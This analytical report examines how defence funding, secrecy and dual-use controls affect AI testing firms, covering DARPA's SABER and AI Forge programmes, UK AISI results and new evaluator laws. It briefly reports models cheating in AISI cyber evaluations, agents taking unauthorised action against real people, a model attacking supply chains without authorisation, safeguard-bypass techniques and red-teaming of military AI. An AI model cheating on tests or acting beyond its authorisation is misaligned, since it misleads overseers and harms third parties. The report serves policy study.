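But the reporting duties rely on companies to report on themselves, and they concern security more than testers' conflicts of interest. Scale's agreement could bring the company under the bill, depending on whether the $100 million threshold counts a contract's ceiling or only actual orders. Even then, the Pentagon could not use a report on who can access a model's weights to judge whether Scale should be testing Donovan. And if a company left an awkward incident out of its report, the Pentagon would need its own experts, or an outside tester with no stake in the product, to notice the omission.

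## What secrecy and dual-use controls do to the findings

A testing firm with no stake in a product may find a serious fault and still be unable to tell anyone outside the Pentagon. Its contract may classify the finding, limit who can read it, or require the agency's permission to publish. The agency often has a good reason, since a description of how a drone's AI fails could help an enemy attack the drone. But the same rules keep evidence from the public and from the firm's other customers.

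### Why testing tools are dual-use

A tool that finds weaknesses in one's own AI systems can usually find them in an opponent's. One example is SABER, DARPA's programme for red-teaming battlefield AI. In its answers to bidders' questions, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA said that it wanted to assess vulnerabilities but was "not interested in defense", and that it would consider ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones. The intended users include the Pentagon's independent testing office and Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. The red team will share what it learns with the makers of the systems it attacks, but the programme does not include strengthening those systems.

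Civilian testers also make dual-use tools. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique for getting around the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. Developers can use such a technique to find gaps before criminals do, but criminals could use it too.

Tests of dangerous knowledge have to contain some of that knowledge. To find out whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs questions on the subject and correct answers, which may be more dangerous than anything the chatbot writes.

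Many other tests carry little risk, such as checking whether a model summarises minutes accurately. Testers may still keep the questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data. DARPA wants AI Forge teams to deal with this problem, known as benchmark contamination.

### The controls a funded firm may face

Classification is the strictest control. The government marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much its release could damage national security. Only people with the right clearance and a need for the information may see it. A classification guide tells contractors which facts are classified, and DARPA restricted access even to the guide for SABER. Bastian gave bidders 19 days from the call's publication to request a copy, which DARPA would send only to eligible organisations.

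*Controlled unclassified information* is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect, even though it is not secret. Contractors must keep it on computer systems that meet set security standards.

A *distribution statement* is a label on a technical document that specifies who may receive it. DARPA put Statement A, which allows anyone to receive the document, on every page of its guide to AI Forge. Statements B to F are more restrictive. Under Statement D, a firm could give a report to another American contractor for the Pentagon but not to a bank.

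Many Pentagon contracts also require agency review before a firm releases anything about its work, even unclassified information. The main exception is *fundamental research*, which DARPA defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should leave such research unrestricted as far as possible and classify it if national security requires control.

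Export controls apply no matter who pays for the work. The State Department licenses exports of military items, and the Commerce Department licenses most dual-use ones. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export. Ordinary testing software can probably be exported to most friendly countries without a licence, and the Commerce Department's rules generally exempt software that anyone can download. A firm might therefore need a licence to sell a sensitive tool to one foreign bank, but not to let anyone download the same tool.

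| Control | Who decides | When | What the firm may tell other clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Authorised government officials | Before secret work starts, though officials can change it later | Nothing secret, unless the client has clearance and a need to know |
| Controlled unclassified information | The agency, using government-wide categories | In the contract, after which the firm marks its documents | Nothing marked, unless the client is also authorised to hold it |
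| Distribution statement | The Pentagon office responsible for the document | Usually when the document is finished | Everything under Statement A, otherwise only what the label allows |
| Agency review | The funding agency | The contract creates the duty, and the agency then reviews each release | Whatever the agency approves |
| Fundamental-research exemption | The funding agency, after the bidder makes its case | Before the award | The research results |
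| Export controls | The State or Commerce Department, though the firm must work out whether it needs a licence | Before each transfer | Usually everything for American clients, but foreign clients may need to wait for a licence |

These rules can make a firm's duties to two customers conflict. Suppose Plumbline, the invented testing firm, learns on a secret Army contract that a widely used image-recognition model fails under certain conditions. A hospital that employs Plumbline uses the same model. Plumbline can't warn the hospital without permission. It could test the hospital's copy and find the fault again, but if it tested those conditions first, the Army might reasonably suspect it of using the secret. The hospital couldn't know that Plumbline was withholding something.

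### An open programme and a restricted one

DARPA treats AI Quantified, its programme for predicting how well AI models will perform, mostly as open science. It refused classified proposals, expected all the work to be unclassified and did not plan to restrict the publication of fundamental research. Foreign organisations could take part if they complied with export controls and other rules.

This openness still depended on DARPA's judgement. Bidders had to state whether their research was fundamental, but the government kept "sole discretion" to decide. If it disagreed, a bidder could either change the plan so the work qualified or accept restrictions. A university's part of a project could count as fundamental even if the main contractor's did not. A firm would at least know the terms before signing.

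SABER's contractors have much less freedom to publish. They need DARPA's permission to release any information or results from the programme, because Bastian expected the research to reveal how military systems perform. They must get that permission before they submit a paper to a journal or conference. One bidder asked whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research without publication limits, and DARPA replied that they too would need approval.

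DARPA thinks contractors can do much of SABER's work in unclassified settings between test events. But anyone attending those events needs a Secret clearance, and foreign organisations can't take part at all. Each team's lead contractor needs at least three American managers with Secret clearances. Bastian's call allowed 90 days after the award to get secure premises ready, but DARPA later told bidders that a lead contractor must be able to store secret data before the award. A small firm with only civilian customers would struggle to meet these conditions, so knowledge of how military AI fails is likely to stay with companies that already work for the military.

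The two programmes also differ in what contractors must hand over. In AI Quantified, the theory teams give the testing teams their results and software, plus proposed tests and the data for them. DARPA encourages open-source release, so outsiders may see the code too. In SABER, the companies that develop attack tools give everything they make to another contractor, which combines the tools into a kit for the government's red team. The red team compiles its tactics and lessons for later military users.

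Kitware works on both programmes, so its staff may have to keep track of what they learned under each contract. If they learned through SABER that a common check was unreliable, they would need DARPA's permission to explain this in a paper about the toolkit they are building for AI Quantified.

AI Forge, DARPA's university programme, is meant to be open. *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, says DARPA wants teams to share their intellectual property with the programme's other members, "preferably under liberal open-source licensing". It tells universities that would not share on these terms not to respond.

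Sharing with members reaches fewer people than publishing does. The members are to be universities, leading AI companies, and defence and security officials, so without an open licence, a new testing method could reach the developers but not the independent firms that test their products.

DARPA also asked whether each university could handle controlled unclassified information and classified research, and gave publication restrictions as an example of a term that might delay a contract. The questions may be routine, but they leave room for restricted projects later. GovSignals lists no published outcomes from AI Forge, so it is too early to tell how much of the work will be released under an open licence.

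### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Secrecy is easiest to justify when nobody can fix a fault quickly. A developer may be able to update a chatbot overnight, but an army might need months to retrain and recertify the model in a vehicle. An enemy who read about the fault could exploit it in the meantime.

Secrecy can also give testers access to systems that outsiders never see. SABER's red team can attack every part of a vehicle's AI system, from its sensors to the computers that retrain its models. The Pentagon would probably not allow this if contractors could publish whatever they found. Commanders could learn more from a restricted test of the real vehicle than from an open test of a substitute.

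Few people can check secret work, because a second team can't repeat a test without clearances, the data and access to the system. Mistakes that outsiders would have caught may therefore survive. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, by contrast, outsiders could see the limits of apparently perfect detectors because IARPA and its testers published the disappointing follow-up experiment.

An agency that reviews every paper could mislead the public by choosing which ones to release, even if it edits none of them. Suppose contractors test 20 military systems, of which 12 pass and eight fail. If the agency approves publication of ten passes and two failures, readers would see a pass rate of 83 per cent, when the true rate was 60 per cent. Drug companies created a similar problem by leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

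The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information in order to prevent embarrassment or conceal a breach of the law. Outsiders can't easily enforce this safeguard, because a fault that embarrasses the Pentagon will often be useful to an enemy too. The Pentagon can also remove information from public view without classifying it, as it did when it took its testing office's annual reports off its website.

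Defenders of secrecy can point out that Congress and government auditors may still see results the public can't. These overseers can force an agency to deal with a fault, and they sometimes tell the public about it in general terms. In 2018 GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. GAO did not name the systems, so taxpayers learned that the problem was widespread without an enemy learning much about how to attack any particular weapon.

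### Ways to publish without helping attackers

A tester can describe its method but withhold the exact inputs that made a system fail. Others can then judge whether the method was sound, though they can't confirm the result. Withholding details may offer less protection as AI improves. In October 2026 UK AISI published research on whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, such as a scientific paper. If agents can do this reliably, restricting access to a dangerous tool is less effective once a paper describing it has been published.

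A tester can also delay publication. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish later, often after about 90 days. UK AISI has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how far this practice suits AI safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the institute already helps companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used.

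A delay works less well for military equipment, which may keep the same fault for years. The agency would also be tempted to keep extending the deadline. To limit this, the contract could require the agency to release the finding by a set date or explain to a congressional committee why it can't.

Many testers publish only summary scores. Irregular, a commercial testing firm, has models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, so publishing every detail could give attackers a working exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* instead gives success rates by difficulty. OpenAI's model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium, 39 per cent of the hard and none in the top "Elite" group.

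Those figures are much higher than those for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored between 14 and 17 per cent on the first three levels. Oddly, both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular may have misjudged the difficulty, or the hard challenges may happen to suit these models. An outsider would need to see the tasks to find out.

A public institute can combine results from many tests, which makes it harder to trace a weakness to one product. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research into more than 30 systems, including tests of their chemistry and biology abilities. Some of its results come from tasks that AISI describes as representative of its full collection, so readers have to trust the selection.

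### A security institute that publishes its results

In December 2026, AISI gave much more detail about Zero Energy, its hardest test of whether AI can break into a computer network. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design, and its involvement evidently did not prevent publication.

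AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
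| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |

AISI also published caveats to these results. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same performance, and a setup error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended. By contrast, CDAO announced more than 800 findings from its test of medical chatbots without naming the models.

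Because AISI published its results, organisations that had no part in the test could see for themselves why the NCSC's warning to reassess their defences was urgent. But AISI published about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, although it had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. By then, OpenAI had itself rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability.

AISI's findings supported that rating, so OpenAI had little reason to object to them. An earlier publication is better evidence of AISI's independence. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had, and OpenAI still gave the institute early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. One case does not prove that testers can always publish bad news safely, and a developer can shut out a small firm more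 easily than a government institute.

AISI has also published its own failures, although it had reputational reasons to keep them quiet. On 21 July 2026 it announced that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which raised doubts about its own scores. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in which it gave AI agents access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI detected the problem on 28 July and published an account with a full technical report on 4 August.

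The Pentagon could not simply copy this approach. AISI tested commercial models on an invented network, so it could publish the results without exposing any real company's defences. SABER's red team attacks equipment that soldiers may use. DARPA could build a mock vehicle for public tests and keep the real one secret, but the public tests would lose some of the realism DARPA wants from SABER.

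## Whether other customers trust a defence-funded evaluator

Banks and hospitals can't read the secret reports that a testing firm writes for the Pentagon, so they have to judge the firm by its reputation, published work and other clients. A defence contract could reassure them, because it suggests that a demanding customer has vetted the firm's staff and found its methods worth paying for. It could also make them wonder what the firm knows but isn't allowed to tell them.

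Nobody seems to have surveyed AI buyers, developers or evaluators' staff on how defence income affects their trust in an evaluator. Most of the evidence comes from single cases and from people with a product to sell or a cause to promote.

### Faculty's work on drones

The best-documented case is Faculty, a London consultancy that tested AI models for the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The Guardian article *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025) reported that Faculty was also developing AI for military drones. Hadean, a British start-up working with Faculty, had announced that the two companies were working on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring how drones could operate in swarms.

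*British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), a Guardian article reposted in full by Rainbow Radio, reports that Faculty cited confidentiality agreements and would not say whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force. The Guardian understood, however, that Faculty's work with Hadean did not involve weapons targeting. A spokesperson said that Faculty helped defence partners build "safer, more robust solutions", followed the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines and had worked on AI safety for a decade.

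The Guardian quoted two critics. Natalie Bennett, a Green member of the House of Lords, objected that one company, Faculty, was winning many government AI contracts while also testing models for the institute. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law, asked how Faculty kept its advice to the institute unbiased, and how it avoided using what it learned there to its advantage in other work. Both objections would apply almost as well to a company that worked for the health service and did no defence work.

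The government had earlier defended Faculty, accurately, as "not conflicted through the development of their own model". But Faculty resold other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and had tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. It later agreed with the French developer Mistral that each would introduce the other to potential clients. A consultancy that earns money when customers adopt a model has a stake in that model's reputation, whoever built it. For anyone relying on Faculty's tests of commercial models, these ties probably matter more than its work on drones.

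The Guardian's story does not appear to have harmed Faculty much. Two months later Andrew van der Lem, who runs the company's defence team, told Coulter (2025), in *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*, that "lots of people got in touch and treated it as an advert". Later in 2025 the AI Safety Fund, whose backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, named Faculty among 11 recipients of more than $5 million in grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Faculty's project was to automate red teaming for biosecurity risks. The fund had called for proposals in late 2024, so it may have chosen Faculty before the story appeared, but it did not withdraw the grant.

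### Businesses that buy AI

A business hiring a tester cares most about competence. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. A Pentagon research award is some evidence of expertise, since officials chose the firm's proposal over others. American awards also involve screening for foreign ties, which may reassure a bank about to show the firm its systems.

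Not all the skills a firm gains from defence work are useful to other customers. A firm that has spent two years trying to fool a drone's cameras will know a lot about attacks on AI, which a bank can use, but it may know very little about how to test whether a lending model treats applicants fairly.

Businesses also want a tester that will still be operating when the next version of the model is released. Government work does less to keep a firm in business than one might expect. Faculty had won public contracts worth at least £26.6 million, with the known ones mostly from civilian departments, yet it lost £4.4 million on sales of £32 million in the year before the Guardian's report. American small-business awards are not a steady income either, since the programme lapsed in 2025.

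Van der Lem's remark is the only direct evidence of how customers reacted to a tester's defence work. It is weak evidence, because he did not say who had got in touch or whether any of them bought anything, and he had good reason to play down the story. There is better evidence on investors, as Howell and colleagues found that the Air Force's open awards helped firms attract venture capital. But investors may back such a firm because they expect it to sell more to the military, so their interest doesn't show that a hospital would trust its test reports.

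There is no well-known case of a business dropping an evaluator over its defence work. That does not show that businesses don't care, because a company that chose another supplier over this would have no reason to announce it.

### AI developers

Developers have to show testers things they would rather keep secret, so an evaluator's security clearances are more useful to them than to most customers. Kalkar and colleagues want the body that approves evaluators to check an evaluator's physical and computer security first. A firm that already stores secret military data should pass easily, while a small nonprofit might have to spend a lot of money to pass.

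Developers' choices suggest that an evaluator's defence work does not deter them. OpenAI let Faculty test o1 when Faculty already had a defence team. After its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic chose Accenture to build up an evaluation practice, although Accenture has a large business serving American defence and intelligence agencies. But developers may like these firms for other reasons. Both help customers adopt AI, so a developer gains from good relations with them.

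A developer could still worry that a tester would tell its military clients about weaknesses in a model. An army might want to exploit one of those weaknesses in an enemy's copy of the model, and would then prefer that the developer didn't fix it. No developer has publicly rejected a tester for this reason. But the danger is greatest when testers have the deepest access to a model, which developers have only recently begun to give.

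### Foreign governments

Defence work may count in an evaluator's favour with allied governments. Van der Lem told Coulter that Faculty would work only with countries allied with the UK, and the company has signed defence deals with several governments. He also argued in the interview that Britain and Europe need "sovereignty in defence" and must protect their supply chains. A European ministry that agreed might prefer Faculty to an American tester, especially one that depended on the Pentagon.

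Governments outside these alliances have more reason for suspicion. Suppose Brazil's central bank hired Plumbline, the invented testing firm, to look for flaws in the AI that monitors its payment system. Plumbline might find a flaw that American intelligence agencies would like to know about. Even if Plumbline kept the flaw secret, the central bank could not confirm this.

Publishing data and methods removes much of the need to trust a defence-funded evaluator. British researchers who used the datasets from IARPA's TrojAI programme could inspect the data themselves without having to trust an American intelligence agency. A confidential report gives a foreign government nothing comparable to inspect. The other evidence is anecdotal and comes almost entirely from allied countries.

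### Campaigners and the public

Civil-society groups have been the most openly distrustful. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the institute also announced a partnership with Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treats the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warns that the models' cyber vulnerabilities make this dangerous. Drone Wars' *Killing By Code* complains of a wider shift towards military AI in Britain at the expense of other policy areas. It cites as an example a letter of 4 July 2025 in which the technology secretary pressed the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, to refocus its work.

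Both groups already criticised military AI, so their objections don't show how a defence contract would affect someone with no settled view. The objections also need different answers. The security institute has since published detailed results and an account of its own failures, which ought to reassure people who feared secrecy but won't satisfy anyone who thinks it wrong to help an army at all.

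Polls of the wider public provide little evidence of how defence money affects trust in evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations, in which 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea and 56 per cent trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI. Those figures do not show whether people would still consider an expert independent if they knew the Pentagon paid most of the expert's salary.

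### Staff and recruits

In 2018, at least a dozen Google employees resigned over the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Thousands signed a petition against the work, and Google eventually withdrew from the project.

Faculty tried to avoid a similar revolt by letting staff opt out of defence projects. Van der Lem estimated that "dozens" of its 400 staff might do so, but said that nobody had walked out or threatened to quit. Even 40 people would be a tenth of the company. He is not a neutral source, and people with the strongest objections may never have applied to work there.

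Other recruits will want defence work because they think it protects their country or because it lets them test systems that few civilians see. Faculty's defence team grew from nothing to about 70 people in four years, so the company evidently found enough of them.

A company of 400 can let staff opt out of defence work much more easily than a company of ten, where a single Army contract may need everybody. Losing a few people also matters more in this field than in most, because specialists are scarce. A small firm that wins a defence contract could lose the person whose reputation persuaded its civilian customers to hire it.

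### How new laws define an independent evaluator

Some customers may look for an official licence rather than investigate a tester's finances. Two state laws passed in 2026 and two federal proposals set out who could qualify, and none of them lists government or defence income as a conflict of interest. The state laws are California's, the text of which is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The federal proposals, both from the U.S. House of Representatives, are the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and an earlier discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

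| Measure | Status | Whom the evaluator must be independent of | What happens to defence income |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Law since September 2026 | The party it assesses, and that party's affiliates | A general duty to manage financial relationships could cover it |
| SB 315, Illinois | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer it audits | The law does not mention it |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | The AI industry | The firm would have to report it as a source of funds, but could keep it |
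| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | A federal centre would write the conflict rules | The centre could decide |

California's law leaves the most room for a stricter rule. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The agency must consider whether each applicant identifies and manages conflicts of interest, "including ensuring financial relationships do not impact the judgment" of the organisation. It could reasonably read this to include a Pentagon contract. However, the law's more specific test covers only the evaluator's relationship with the party it assesses. The evaluator must not depend on that party for its operations or management, but may charge it a normal fee.

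Each designated organisation must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on any change in its funding sources that is relevant to its conflicts of interest or independence. A firm that had always relied on defence contracts might have no change to report, so disclosure of that funding will depend largely on what the agency asks for in the first application. A firm may redact details to protect national security, but must explain the redaction as far as it can.

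Designation in California is voluntary, and no developer has to hire a designated organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and, according to CIO Dive, includes standards for independence and transparency.

The Illinois test is narrower than "financially independent", the phrase Kalkar and colleagues use to summarise it. A large developer may not hire an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party", but it can pay the auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe its procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any such conflicts of the people who worked on the audit, but it need not list the firm's own contracts. An auditor that earned 90 per cent of its income from the Pentagon could therefore qualify without disclosing this.

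The omission may do little harm in Illinois. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so auditors will not have to judge how the Pentagon uses a model. They could still face pressure over a developer that the Pentagon relies on or has fallen out with.

The FRONTIER Act would go further on disclosure by requiring its verification organisations to report their funding sources and how they earn revenue, which would include any defence contracts. But the declared purpose is "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The Commerce Department would license applicants that showed this independence and revoke the licence of any that lost it. Government auditors would report on this independence to Congress every year. The bill leaves it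 to later regulations whether an organisation's customers would see the funding figures. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees.

The Great American AI Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license evaluators and write their conflict-of-interest rules. The centre would have to consult the defence secretary, the intelligence agencies and others when developing methods for its own evaluations. Legislators evidently saw these bodies as a source of expertise, which is understandable for tests of cyberattack or biological weapons. But this consultation makes the centre less likely to write a rule against evaluators' dependence on these bodies.

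Lawmakers had good reason to start with AI companies, which choose and pay many of the testers of their own products. As a result, a customer can't treat a licence under any of these measures as evidence that the evaluator is independent of the military.

### What happened to Anthropic

A powerful government customer can do more to a supplier that offends it than decline to renew a contract, as a dissatisfied bank might. In 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop restrictions from its contract with the Pentagon, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label can worry customers who have no interest in the dispute.

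Anthropic could withstand this better than a testing firm, because it had many commercial customers and a product that few companies can match. If Plumbline had won its large Phase III contract, losing it would cut the firm's revenue by more than two-thirds. A label like Anthropic's might then scare off the banks and hospitals that supplied the rest.

The dispute was over how the Pentagon could use a model, so it does not show that the Pentagon punishes testers for unwelcome results. For an evaluator, the nearest equivalent would be insisting on the right to publish or refusing to test autonomous weapons. A firm that had watched the dispute might decide not to do either, without anyone outside knowing.

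A testing firm can also be caught in a dispute between its clients. If the Pentagon blacklists a developer, a firm that works for both may have to keep the developer's models out of its military work, and could worry that the connection will hurt its chances of winning the next defence contract. Dropping the developer would protect the firm's defence income, but it would show every other developer that the firm puts the Pentagon first.

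An evaluator that refuses to change a report for a defence client might improve its reputation with other customers. If it were known to have lost a contract for refusing, that would be better proof of its independence than any policy on its website, but few small firms could afford to lose the contract.

### Many funders and partial disclosure

Having several funders is one way to survive such a loss. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and tests models, received commitments of more than $30 million from multiple funders in 2025. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it argues that a diverse funding base helps it stay independent while working with AI developers and government agencies, and helps it survive changes in what funders want.

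An organisation with five equal funders loses only a fifth of its income if it offends one of them. But FAR.AI names its five principal supporters without saying how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether one supplied most of the money.

Counting the five funders separately also overstates the number of independent decisions behind the money. Schmidt Sciences funds FAR.AI directly and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, another of the five. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave to the AI Safety Fund too, as did Jaan Tallinn, an investor who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These overlaps don't make FAR.AI's research untrustworthy, and a funder has less control over a recipient's behaviour when several others also fund it.

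A defence contractor with contracts from the Army, the Navy and DARPA should be careful about counting them as three independent customers. It can risk upsetting one programme office, but all three answer to the same defence secretary, and being labelled a supply-chain risk could affect all three contracts at once. Income from banks, hospitals or a foreign ally would give the firm more protection.

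Customers can rarely check an evaluator's defence ties, because firms tend to disclose defence work when it makes good publicity. ObjectSecurity advertises its federal experience to buyers, but Dynamo AI and Striveworks did not disclose the value of their Army awards. Faculty confirmed that it had defence clients but refused to describe the work. FAR.AI lists no defence agency among its principal supporters, though it may have smaller defence funders. In-Q-Tel acknowledges that it does not announce all its investments.

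None of these firms appears to publish what share of its income comes from defence and intelligence agencies. A firm could usually disclose that percentage without revealing what any secret contract was for, and a bank could ask for it before signing.
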